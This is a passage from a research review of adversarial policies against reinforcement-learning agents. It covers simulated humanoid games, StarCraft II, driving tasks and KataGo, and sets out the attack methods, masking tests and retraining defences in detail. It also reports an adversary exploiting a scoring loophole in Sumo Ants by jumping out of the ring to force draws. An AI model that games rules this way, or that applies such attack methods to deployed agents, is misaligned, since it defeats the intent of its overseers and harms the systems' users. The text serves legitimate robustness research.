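The table gives the win rates of the adversary and of ordinary, random and limp opponents against one victim in each humanoid game. The figures come from the paper and slides by Gleave and colleagues. The last column gives the range for the whole game.

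| Game | Adversary | Ordinary opponent | Random or limp opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 80% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 71% | under 1% |

The clearest result is in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner's win rate fell from about 53% to 14%. The search for PPO settings had not used this game, so the result does not come from tuning PPO to it. The adversary curled into a ball on the ground and never stood up, and the runner often fell without either robot touching the other. An independent reproduction, the Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same behaviour but a lower win rate for the adversary, at 71%.

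The gain in Kick and Defend is smaller because ordinary goalies already won most games. Even a limp goalie won at least 30% of games, since kickers sometimes miss an undefended goal. The adversarial goalie lay on the ground with its limbs contorted and didn't try to block the ball. Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings*, which reran the published code, describes kickers that hesitated until time ran out, fell on the way to the ball or missed it.

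In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won about 63% and 44% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It is also less clear here that the adversary was confusing its victims, because a kneeling wrestler is hard to knock over and some of these wins may have come from a sound defensive posture.

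In Sumo Ants the attack mostly failed, winning at most 12% of games.

The runner's fall to 14% shows that it and its self-play partner were not at a Nash equilibrium. The ants did well, but they may not have been at one either, because a better search might have found an adversary that beats them.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Unfamiliarity alone can't explain why victims lose to adversarial opponents in You Shall Not Pass. A blocker that moves at random or lies limp is also unlike anything the runner faced in training, yet it almost never wins. Unfamiliarity explains more in Kick and Defend, where such opponents win up to half of their games.

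Training for 20 million steps against a victim that never adapts doesn't seem to improve every opponent. Gleave told Filan that the team had applied the same attack starting from an ordinary opponent instead of random weights, and the opponent didn't improve. It seems to have reached a local equilibrium with the victim, where small changes to its behaviour don't help and the curled-up strategy is too different to reach by small steps. An adversary that starts from random weights has no conventional strategy to unlearn. Gleave suspects that starting from random weights also limits the attack, because there may be other adversarial policies that it rarely finds.

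The adversary might also win by physically blocking the runner. If so, a runner that could not see the adversary should do at least as badly. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" victim, a runner with the same network as the original but with the opponent's position in its observations replaced by a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, while the normal runner won 14%. This shows that the adversary in You Shall Not Pass wins by affecting what the runner sees.

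Masking is not a practical defence, because the masked runner is worse at avoiding an opponent that tries to block it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time against the normal runner and 78% against the masked one.

These results form a cycle in which the adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary. Self-play works best when skill is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a strong opponent also beats weaker ones. Real football and sumo are roughly like this, since professionals reliably beat amateurs, and Gleave and colleagues had not expected such a strong cycle in the simulated versions. The masked runner's success is also odd because extra information should never hurt an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore whatever is not useful, but the normal runner had not learned when to ignore its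 opponent.

Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in the other games. The Safe RL Team confirmed the result only in You Shall Not Pass, where its masked runner also won 99% of games. In Kick and Defend, masking did not help any of the team's three kickers against the adversary trained to beat that kicker. One kicker's win rate stayed at about 38%, and the others' fell from 33% to 2% and from 18% to less than 1%.

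The two teams may have tested different masks. According to the Safe RL Team, the observations in these other games give the opponent's position relative to the victim. If that value never changes, the opponent appears to move with the victim. The Safe RL Team believes that the original experiment corrected the value as the victim moved. If so, the reproduction shows that the masking test depends on how the experimenter hides the opponent, but it does not refute the original finding. The evidence that adversaries win through the victim's observations is much stronger for the runner than for the kickers and wrestlers.

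### Do larger bodies make victims easier to confuse?

Image classifiers tend to be more vulnerable when they have more inputs. Gleave and colleagues proposed that a victim is likewise easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. They compared two bodies in the same task, Sumo. A humanoid opponent's position takes up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, and an ant's takes up 15. The best adversaries won 44% to 87% of games between humanoids, compared with at most 12% between ants.

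The comparison has a serious flaw, which Gleave acknowledged to Filan. An ant has four legs and a low centre of gravity, so it stays up even if it just applies constant force to its joints. A humanoid has to balance all the time, so the same mistake is much more likely to topple it. Filan suggested pitting an ant adversary against a humanoid victim, which would separate the two explanations. The policies that Bansal and colleagues released did not include that match, and Gleave and colleagues used only those policies so that nobody could blame their results on badly trained victims.

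In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) later varied the number of inputs without changing the players' bodies. They attacked agents in Simple Push, a game with two simple players and two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out by watching. The PPO attack found no adversarial policy in the standard game. They then let each player send the other one of 50 symbols at every step. The symbols didn't affect movement, but the attack now worked, and an adversary playing the defender earned almost twice the return of a defender trained by self-play.

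This is better evidence that the number of inputs matters, because the result doesn't depend on the victims' ability to stay upright. But it doesn't isolate the number of inputs, because the channel also gave the adversary more freedom. A player can send any symbol at any time, while a robot's limbs have limited reach and can't pass through each other. The adversary's role also mattered. As the aggressor, it did only slightly better than a self-play agent, even after twice as much training as its victim. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the defender can mislead its victim because it knows the target, while the aggressor has to rely on what it sees.

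They also attacked agents in Laser Tag, a grid-based game, and succeeded against some victims but not others. On average, the adversary needed just under 15 million steps to outperform a victim that had trained for 25 million, or nearly 60% of the victim's training. The figure was 3% in the humanoid games, but the victims there had trained for much longer.

### Activations in the victim's network

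Masking shows that the runner's observations cause its failure, but not what goes wrong in its network. To investigate this, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of victims' policy networks, 128 numbers at each step, for 20,000 steps against each of several opponents. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a combination of bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent, then used it to calculate how likely the activations from other games were.

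The adversary produced less likely activations in the victim's network than any other opponent did. Ordinary opponents other than the original one produced activations about as likely as new data from the original, except in Sumo Humans. In a two-dimensional map of one kicker's activations, games against the adversary formed a separate group that was more spread out than the rest.

The victim's network is therefore in an unusual state when it loses. But unusual activations can't be the whole cause, because the victim's activations against a random opponent were only slightly more likely than those against the adversary, and the runner beats a random opponent more than 99% of the time. The adversary seems to have found a particular kind of unusual state that leads to bad actions.

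In the interview with Filan, Gleave's best guess is that the victims rely on cues that are useful against ordinary opponents but easy to manipulate. For example, a kicker might learn that the direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, and step the other way. If a goalie twists its body far beyond the normal range, the kicker may overreact and lose its balance. This would explain why one of the victims was not much affected when the OpenAI team pushed it with random forces, which do not exploit any misleading cue. Nobody in the study identified such a cue in a victim's network.

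Gleave and colleagues also suggest using the mixture model as an alarm that switches the victim to a cautious policy when its activations look unlikely. But in their Sumo Humans data, two ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from the random opponent, so an alarm strict enough to catch random play would also go off in many normal matches.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against its adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this in two ways with the runner in You Shall Not Pass. In one, the runner trained only against the adversary. In the other, it faced either the adversary or the ordinary blocker in each game, chosen at random. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports that this extra training lasted 20 million steps, as long as the adversary's own training.

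Both versions cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%. The runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The runner that trained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave calls this a small drop in performance, but the runner lost about a sixth of its former wins. The loss fits the idea that the original runner used cues that help in normal play but are easy to manipulate, and that retraining made it rely on them less.

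Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner. In one example from the team's slides, a new adversary won 88% of games against the retrained runner and 76% against the original runner, which it had never trained against.

The new adversaries lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner is "meaningfully more robust", because an opponent now has to interfere with it physically. The runner may be harder to confuse, but its worst-case win rate did not improve, and the new attack used the same training procedure as the old one. Retraining removed the first weakness but not the weakness to tripping, which was probably there from the start,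 since the new adversary also beats the original runner.

A defence should be tested against a new adversary trained to beat the defended victim. Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not do this in a 2021 study, which found that training against a strong attack protected victims from weaker ones. In Go, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes defended programs that usually beat the adversary they had trained against but lost to a later one.

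Czempin and Gleave's own defence trains the victim from the start against a population of opponents that differ only in their random starting weights, in the hope that a new adversary will resemble one of them. In Laser Tag, with populations of 20 to 80 opponents, attackers generally needed more steps to find a winning policy when the population was larger. In Simple Push, adversaries no longer did better than self-play opponents, and two opponents worked about as well as larger populations. Every opponent trains for as long as the victim, so training a victim for 25 million steps against 80 opponents requires about 2 billion steps in total.

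## Methods that improve on the PPO-trained opponent

Gleave and colleagues' adversaries learned only from the result of each game, which doesn't show where the victim is weak. Later methods give the adversary more information to learn from, and most still train it with PPO. However, the attacker usually needs more access to the victim, and may have to see its observations, actions or rewards.

### Rewarding moves that change the victim's response

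Wu and colleagues assume that a victim trained by self-play normally chooses good actions. If it then acts very differently in almost the same situation, the new action is probably worse. They therefore add a term to PPO's objective that rewards the adversary for changing the victim's next action a lot and its next observation only a little:

$$L_{\text{ad}} = \lVert \hat{a}_v - a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_v - o_v \rVert_1$$

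Here $o_v$ and $a_v$ are the victim's observation and action at the next step of a recorded game. The symbols with hats are what the victim would have seen and done if the adversary had used its updated policy one step earlier. The $\ell_1$ norm sums the absolute changes. A move that shifts the victim's observation by a total of 0.1 and its action by 0.6 scores 0.5, while one that shifts them by 0.8 and 0.9 scores only 0.1, because the victim may have good reason to act differently when its situation has changed that much.

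The attacker doesn't have the victim's network, so Wu and colleagues train two networks to predict what the victim would have seen and done. The first, $H$, approximates the dynamics by predicting the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The second, $F$, approximates the victim's policy by predicting its action from that next observation. In You Shall Not Pass, the observation has 380 numbers and the action 17. Both networks predict a single outcome instead of a probability distribution, which saves computation but ignores any randomness in the victim.

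The new term can only help when the victim is responding to the adversary. A Pong player may watch the ball for most of a rally and pay little attention to the other paddle. The attacker therefore gives the term a weight $\lambda$ that changes from step to step. Gradients through $F$ show how strongly each number in the observation affects the victim's predicted action. The attacker keeps only the numbers that describe the adversary, scales them by their importance, sets the rest to zero and runs $F$ again. If $I$ is the largest resulting change in the predicted action, the weight is

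$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + I}$$

A small $I$ means that the adversary's part of the observation is nearly enough on its own to produce the victim's action, so the victim must be relying on it. Smaller values of $I$ therefore get larger weights. For example, $I = 0.25$ gives a weight of 0.8, and $I = 4$ gives 0.2. Wu and colleagues then rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1.

In each training iteration, the adversary plays a batch of games against the victim. The attacker estimates the advantages as in plain PPO, updates $H$ and $F$ on the new games, and calculates $\lambda$ for every step. The attacker then updates the adversary's policy to increase $L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{ad}}$, where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary clipped objective.

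The extra term measures change from the victim's action in the latest games, which is a weakness because that action may already be a mistake once the adversary has begun to win. Moving the victim away from a mistake could help the victim. The PPO term still rewards winning, which should limit this effect.

The attack needs the victim's observations and actions at every step. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because both players take their observations from the same environment. However, each robot in You Shall Not Pass also senses the contact forces on its own joints, and its opponent does not receive those readings, so the attacker needs more information than its own player gets. Wu and colleagues accept that the attack would be harder if the attacker had to infer the victim's observations.

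### The learning curves and what explains them

Wu and colleagues tested the method on You Shall Not Pass and on a simulated Pong game in which each player observes only 13 numbers. They trained eight adversaries per method and plotted the average win rate as a learning curve. They write "iterations", but their charts count environment steps, which are the unit in this table:

| Game | Final win rate, PPO baseline | Final win rate, new method | Steps to win 50%, PPO baseline | Steps to win 50%, new method |
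|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | about 50% | about 60% | 20 million | 11 million |
| Pong | about 90% | about 100% | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

The new method's win rates also varied less between runs. The reduction in training in You Shall Not Pass looks large partly because the baseline levels off just above 50%, so it reaches 50% only near the end of training. A 50% win rate is also modest, since an ordinary blocker wins 47% of games against this runner. Gleave and colleagues reported 86% for the baseline, but that figure is for the best of their five adversaries, while Wu and colleagues report the average of eight.

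The weighting seems to matter more than the extra term. With a constant weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08, the adversary won about 50% of games, no better than plain PPO. These constants are small compared with weights that can reach 1, so this test alone can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of size. But with weights based on random importance scores, the win rate fell to about 40%, so weighting the wrong moments did worse than leaving the term out. Three ways of calculating importance from gradients all gave win rates of about 60%.

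Wu and colleagues also replaced $F$ with the victim's real policy network, and the learning curve hardly changed. An attacker who can watch the victim's observations and actions therefore gains little from also having its weights, at least in these two games. The choice of norm mattered more. With an $\ell_2$ norm, the attack did worse than plain PPO in You Shall Not Pass but worked as well as the original in Pong. They attribute this difference between the games to the much larger observations in You Shall Not Pass.

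### What retraining cost the victims

Wu and colleagues then used the same algorithm to retrain the victims against their adversaries. The retrained victims won more than 95% of games against those adversaries in both environments. However, the retrained runner won only 16.3% of games on average (range 6% to 25%) against a regular agent trained by self-play. The original runner had won about 53% against an ordinary blocker. The retrained Pong player kept more of its ability and won 41.4% of games against a regular agent.

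The likely cause is that the victims met only the adversary during retraining. Wu and colleagues suggest mixing in games against regular agents, which Gleave and colleagues had already found to work better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, used this mix to retrain victims from five games. Their retrained runner won 59% of games against a regular agent, compared with 60% before retraining. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies, retraining raised the victim's win rate against a regular agent from 46% to 83%. So large a gain suggests that the StarCraft II victim was not fully trained beforehand.

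### Exploring more widely

An attacker who can't see the victim's observations can still make the adversary search more thoroughly. Plain PPO explores mainly through the randomness in its actions and tends to refine the first strategy that wins some games.

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) adds a bonus to the adversary's objective for exploring, in a method called IMAP (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy). "Intrinsic" motivation is reward that the learner generates for itself, as distinct from the reward for winning. The paper proposes four versions:

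- The state-coverage bonus encourages the adversary to visit all kinds of states about equally often.
- The policy-coverage bonus encourages it to leave the regions it has already explored.
- The risk bonus encourages it to lure the victim into states that are bad for the victim.
- The divergence bonus encourages it to keep behaving differently from its own earlier policies.

IMAP is a black-box attack that needs neither the victim's value function nor the rewards from its training. With the policy-coverage bonus, one adversary learned to block its opponent in a natural way, unlike the blocker that curled up on the ground. But the bonus rewards the adversary for something other than beating the victim, and according to the paper, this may distract it late in training, when it should be perfecting an attack it has already found. Reducing the bonus over time could limit this.

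### When the adversary's gain is not the victim's loss

An adversary that maximises its own reward harms the victim most reliably in a zero-sum game, but many games are not zero-sum. A draw may cost both players the same penalty, and players may collect rewards along the way that have little effect on the opponent. Guo and colleagues therefore train the adversary to maximise the gap between the two players' expected returns:

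$$J = V^\alpha(s) - V^v(s)$$

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1, and a draw −1 to both players. An adversary that maximises its own reward gains nothing by drawing instead of losing. Under the new objective, a win scores 2, a draw 0 and a loss −2, so a draw is better than a loss.

Because the victim's policy is fixed, its expected return depends only on what the adversary does. The attacker can therefore train a second value network that estimates the victim's return from the adversary's own observations. Each update favours actions with a high advantage for the adversary and a low advantage for the victim, and applies PPO's clipping to both. The attacker needs the victim's reward at every step, but not its observations or weights. Guo and colleagues argue that rewards are often easy to work out from the result of a game and from visible statistics, such as the number of enemies killed.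 An attacker who can't see the rewards could train the adversary where they are visible and use it elsewhere.

They also prove that an ideal version of the update never reduces the gap. The proof combines a lower bound on the adversary's new return with an upper bound on the victim's. Both bounds are exact when the policy doesn't change, so any update that raises the difference between them must raise the true gap. The practical algorithm replaces the bounds with clipping, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

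In StarCraft II, the new adversary won 98% of games and the PPO baseline won 31%. The difference was smaller in the simulated robot games, where one player's gain is usually the other's loss. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gap in StarCraft II to the game's many intermediate rewards, which an adversary can collect without harming the victim. A plain PPO adversary could instead be rewarded only for winning, as Gleave and colleagues did, but a single reward at the end of a long strategy game gives little guidance.

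In a strictly zero-sum game, the new objective is twice the old one, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical advantage over the PPO baseline in that case.

They also hid the adversary from the victim, as Gleave and colleagues had done, to see whether it was winning by affecting what the victim saw. The table gives the percentage of games that the victim won or drew:

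| Game | New adversary, victim sees it | New adversary, hidden | PPO baseline, victim sees it | PPO baseline, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14 | 94 | 45 | 97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26 | 98 | 48 | 97 |
| Sumo Humans | 53 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Sumo Ants | 86 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 24 | 64 | 98 |

In the first two games, both adversaries win almost entirely by influencing what the victim observes. In StarCraft II, a victim that could not see its opponent still lost 76% of games to the new adversary, but almost never lost to the PPO baseline. The new adversary may simply play StarCraft II well, so its 98% win rate may be only partly evidence of a hidden flaw in the victim.

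Hiding the adversary made no difference in Sumo Ants because the new adversary had learned to exploit a loophole in the original rules. It jumped out of the ring before touching its opponent, which counts as a draw under those rules but as a loss under the scoring that Gleave and colleagues used. It won or drew about 88% of its games.

In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against the weaker PPO baseline won or drew only 4% of games against the new adversary. A victim retrained against the new adversary won or drew 89% of games against that adversary and 99% against the baseline.

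### Adversaries that sabotage a shared task

Maximising the gap between the players' rewards fails when they share one reward, because the gap is then always zero. Minimising the victim's reward doesn't work well either, because the adversary can ruin the task for both players, as it did in the coin-collecting game.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* restricts the adversary to "rational" policies, meaning those that would be the best choice with at least one possible partner. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each earns 1 point if they pass on matching sides and nothing if they don't. The adversary can also block the corridor, in which case both robots lose a point. If the victim always keeps left, an unrestricted adversary blocks the way. The restriction rules out blocking, which isn't the best choice with any partner. The adversary instead keeps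 right, which would be the best choice with a partner who also kept right, and the victim scores zero. This exposes a real weakness, since the victim could learn to adapt to its partner.

It is hard to build this restriction directly into a training objective, so rational policy gradient (RPG) introduces another policy, called the manipulator. The adversary learns only to cooperate with the manipulator. The manipulator, in turn, learns to behave in such a way that whatever the adversary learns from it works badly with the victim. If $\theta$ is the adversary's weights and $\theta^M$ the manipulator's, the two updates are

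$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha_1 \nabla_{\theta}\, U(\theta, \theta^M), \qquad \theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M - \alpha_2 \nabla_{\theta^M}\, U_v(\theta')$$

The first update makes a temporary copy of the adversary that has a higher expected return, $U$, when playing with the manipulator. This copy then plays with the victim, whose return is $U_v$. The second update changes the manipulator to lower $U_v$, which requires calculating how the manipulator's behaviour affected the adversary's learning. Finally, the real adversary takes one ordinary learning step with the manipulator. The adversary also plays a few training games with the victim so that the victim's behaviour is not completely unfamiliar to it. The attacker discards the manipulator after training.

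In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen, a victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with the RPG adversary. The victim had learned to move around the kitchen clockwise, and the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so each cook waited for the other to get out of the way.

RPG doesn't always find such a weakness. In the coin-collecting game, a self-play victim that averaged 0.98 in training still scored 0.96 against the RPG adversary. A variant of the attack cut the same victim's score to 0.16, so the victim was not robust and the original attack had missed its weakness. The variant trains a third agent alongside the victim and looks for a partner with whom that agent does well and the victim does badly.

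RPG uses a simpler algorithm than PPO because clipping might interfere with the calculation that passes through the adversary's learning step. It needs games with the victim and access to the shared reward, but it doesn't need the victim's weights. Adding RPG's manipulators made training about three times slower in the paper's experiments on training diverse teams. There is no proof that the adversary ends up with a truly rational policy. Restricting the adversary to rational policies makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because the opponent that harms the victim most is already playing its own best response.

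### Bystanders that never play the victim

The attacker may not be able to take part in the victim's task. For this case, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains neutral agents, which share the same space but belong to neither side. A neutral agent could be another car on the road or, in StarCraft II, a soldier outside both armies.

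A neutral agent has no game of its own to win, and the victims' rewards are usually private, so Peng and colleagues reward the agent for damaging the victims and delaying their task, two common causes of failure. The attacker sets the weight of each cause by hand.

Calculating this reward at every step would require a complete view of the environment. Peng and colleagues avoid this by training a network with memory to estimate the reward from the little that the neutral agents can see. The network receives a correction only at the end of an episode, when the attacker learns whether the victims succeeded. It then adjusts its estimates so that their sum over the episode matches the result:

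$$L = \left(R_{\text{end}} - \sum_t M(o_t)\right)^2$$

Here $M(o_t)$ is the estimated reward for the partial observation at step $t$, and $R_{\text{end}}$ is the reward calculated from the final result. In effect, the network learns to distribute this final reward over the steps that led to it.

The attack cut the victims' win rates from between 95% and 100% to 10% or less on four StarCraft II maps. On a simulated highway with two other vehicles, three adversarial cars cut the win rate of three victims from 100% to 12%. At a junction, three adversarial cars cut a single victim's win rate from 72% to 28%. Cooperating adversaries can obstruct traffic in more ways than one opponent can, and Peng and colleagues found that adding adversaries made the attack easier.

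Peng and colleagues trained their agents with QMIX, an algorithm for teams that combines each agent's Q-values into one team value, and compared their estimated reward with a traditional one. Their results don't show an improvement over the PPO baseline. On a map with eight soldiers on each side, the estimated reward lowered the victims' win rate by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the traditional reward. With two adversaries on this map, training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. On another map, both rewards lowered the win rate by 90 points.

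### Predicting the victim's next move

*Imitating Opponent to Win* uses a copy of the victim during the game, whereas Wu and colleagues use theirs only during training. At each step, the copy predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction along with its usual observation. The adversary is trained to maximize its own reward minus the victim's, as in the method of Guo and colleagues.

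The imitator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the victim's recorded actions from the imitator's. The imitator learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the victim's. An enhanced version of the attack also rewards the imitator for beating the adversary, to compensate for the small amount of data on the victim early in training. The adversary then trains against a slightly stronger opponent than the real victim.

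The victim is hard to imitate because its recorded behaviour depends on the adversary's, which keeps changing. The paper proves that an imitator trained alongside one adversary remains nearly as good with another if the two adversaries' policies are similar enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the bound contains a factor of nearly 10,000, so it guarantees little unless the policies are almost identical.

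The table gives each adversary's win rate, in percent, over 1,000 games against the same victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked:

| Game | Ordinary opponent | PPO baseline | Guo and colleagues | Imitation | Enhanced imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

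Both imitation attacks beat the PPO baseline in the three humanoid games. However, much of the gain in Kick and Defend and all of it in You Shall Not Pass may come from the reward they share with Guo and colleagues' method. Prediction clearly helped in Sumo Humans, where the win rate rose from 36% to 73%. In Sumo Ants, every attack won less often than an ordinary opponent, but the imitation attacks and Guo and colleagues' method mostly forced draws and avoided defeat in about 80% of games.

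A second experiment supports this reading. The adversaries played again with the victim's position hidden from them, although the imitation adversary still received the imitator's predictions. In Sumo Humans, the PPO baseline's win rate fell from 22% to zero and that of Guo and colleagues' adversary fell from 36% to 1%, while the imitation adversary still won 69%. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rates of even the adversaries without an imitator fell by only a few percentage points. A blocker that wins by lying on the ground doesn't depend much on seeing the runner, so predicting the runner's next move can't help it much.

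The imitation attack needs the victim's states, actions and rewards, which is more than either Wu's or Guo's method requires. Retraining against the enhanced adversary produced stronger victims than retraining against the earlier attacks. A kicker retrained this way won 91% of games against the enhanced adversary, compared with 31% for a kicker retrained against the PPO baseline. Its win rate against ordinary goalies also rose, from 71% to 87%. The adversarial tests used the same adversary the kicker had trained against, so they don't show how it would fare against a new one.

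An attacker can also use a copy of the victim to reduce how often it has to play the real one. Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversaries in a simulated football game. Ordinary PPO adversaries with unlimited access to the victims won by an average of about 11 points per game. Casper then trained imitators of the victims from recordings and let new adversaries practise against the imitators before playing the real victims. In other experiments, a model of the victim gave the adversary extra information, much as in the later imitation attack. Casper calls the findings preliminary, but the approach suits an attacker who can record the victim freely and play it only rarely.

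### Rewards written by a language model

The methods of Wu and Guo apply the same objective to every victim. Jiang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, to write a reward function for each task. Given a description of the environment and its variables, GPT-4o writes four candidate functions as code. The attacker briefly trains an adversary with each one and records how its success rate and the parts of its reward change. GPT-4o is then used separately to pick the best candidate from these records, and the next round builds on it. The process took four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o, plus the training runs to test the candidates.

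For Sumo Humans, the final reward function rewarded the adversary for keeping its torso high and upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the victim. The emphasis shifted from stability to aggression as the adversary won more often. These rewards come throughout the game, so they provide far more guidance than a single result at the end. Jiang and colleagues describe them as tailored to the victim's weaknesses, but standing firmly and holding the centre would help against almost any wrestler, so some of the gain may come from better wrestling in general.

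After this training, the attacker looks for critical states, where a mistake by the victim does the most harm. To find them, it uses PPO to train an auxiliary policy that minimizes the victim's return by choosing a limited number of states in which to replace the victim's action with a random one. The adversary then trains further with a bonus for changing the victim's action in those states. The bonus has the same form as the extra term of Wu and colleagues and uses the same kind of learned copies, but it applies only in critical states instead of varying with the victim's attention.

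Jiang and colleagues compared the attack with the PPO baseline and the method of Guo and colleagues in three robot games and three driving tasks. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Task | PPO baseline | Guo and colleagues | Language-model reward | With critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37 | 51 | 60 | 65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 80 | 87 | 91 |
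| Motorway merge | 33 | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Motorway exit | 28 | 41 | 51 | 55 |
| Motorway cut-in | 27 | 33 | 51 | 54 |

The written rewards accounted for most of the improvement, adding 19 to 29 percentage points to the PPO baseline. The critical-state bonus added another 3 to 7 points. It helped the two older attacks by a similar amount, so an attacker could combine it with other rewards.

The critical states did mark moments when the victim was vulnerable. In Kick and Defend, random actions in those states raised the victim's failure rate from 48% to 83%, while the same number at randomly chosen moments raised it only to 51%. But finding these states requires overriding the victim's actions during training. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the victim's observations but can't modify its actions, so the attacker would need to run a copy of the victim in a simulator. A developer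 testing its own agent could easily do this, but a rival who can only play against the victim could not.

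## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and what they cost

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were clumsy by human standards, so a more capable agent might not have shared their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays far better than any human.

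Go ought to favour the victim, because KataGo learned by self-play in a zero-sum game and the adversary can only place a stone or pass. KataGo also searches ahead before each move, which may help it avoid mistakes that its neural network would make alone.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

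KataGo's network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. From a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

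$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\,\hat{\pi}(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored from $c$ onward, $\hat{\pi}(c \mid x)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $S$ counts the positions explored so far. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the search favours less-explored moves. If $\alpha = 1$ and $S(x) = 101$, a move with an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 49 explored positions scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A move with an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 9 explored positions scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the search tries it next. On the opponent's turns, a similar formula favours the moves that are worst for KataGo.

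Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search and is superhuman above 128 visits. These estimates come partly from games between programs and depend on skill being transitive, which the attack shows is not always true.

### Training against a frozen copy

As in the PPO baseline attack, the adversary trains against a victim whose policy never changes, but Wang and colleagues replaced PPO with a training method like KataGo's own. The adversary's policy head learns to imitate the outcome of its search, and its value head learns to predict who will win. It learns only from its own moves, since imitating the victim's would make it play more like KataGo. It starts from random weights and loses nearly all its early games, but it can still learn from them because the network is also trained to predict details such as which player will own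 each point.

The adversary's search also has to differ from KataGo's, which models the opponent with the searcher's own network and so would often miss a blunder that only the victim would make. The adversary instead draws the victim's simulated replies from the victim's policy head. If the victim's network gives a blunder a 90% probability, about nine in ten simulated replies will be that blunder. The attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position, but doesn't need its weights or gradients. Wang and colleagues call this "gray-box" access, which a rival who can only play games against the victim would not have.

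This model needs little compute because it treats the victim as if it didn't search. A more accurate version runs a complete search for each simulated reply, which multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits. A partial search may be a good compromise. Wang and colleagues examined five games in which the adversary made a mistake that gave up a winning position against KataGo at a million visits. Giving the simulated victim 10 visits would have prevented the mistake in two of the games, and 100 visits in three.

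The adversary that eventually beat KataGo at superhuman settings was trained on a curriculum of gradually stronger victims. It began against an early KataGo network without search and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. After 11 networks, it reached the strongest. The victim's search then increased in steps to 131,072 visits, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games at nearly every step.

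### The objection about scoring

An earlier adversary used a much simpler trick to win 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would win easily. Under the computer rules used in these games, most of these stones stay on the board, and KataGo gets no points for empty areas that also border the adversary's stones. Some observers therefore argued that KataGo had passed as a human would and lost on a technicality.

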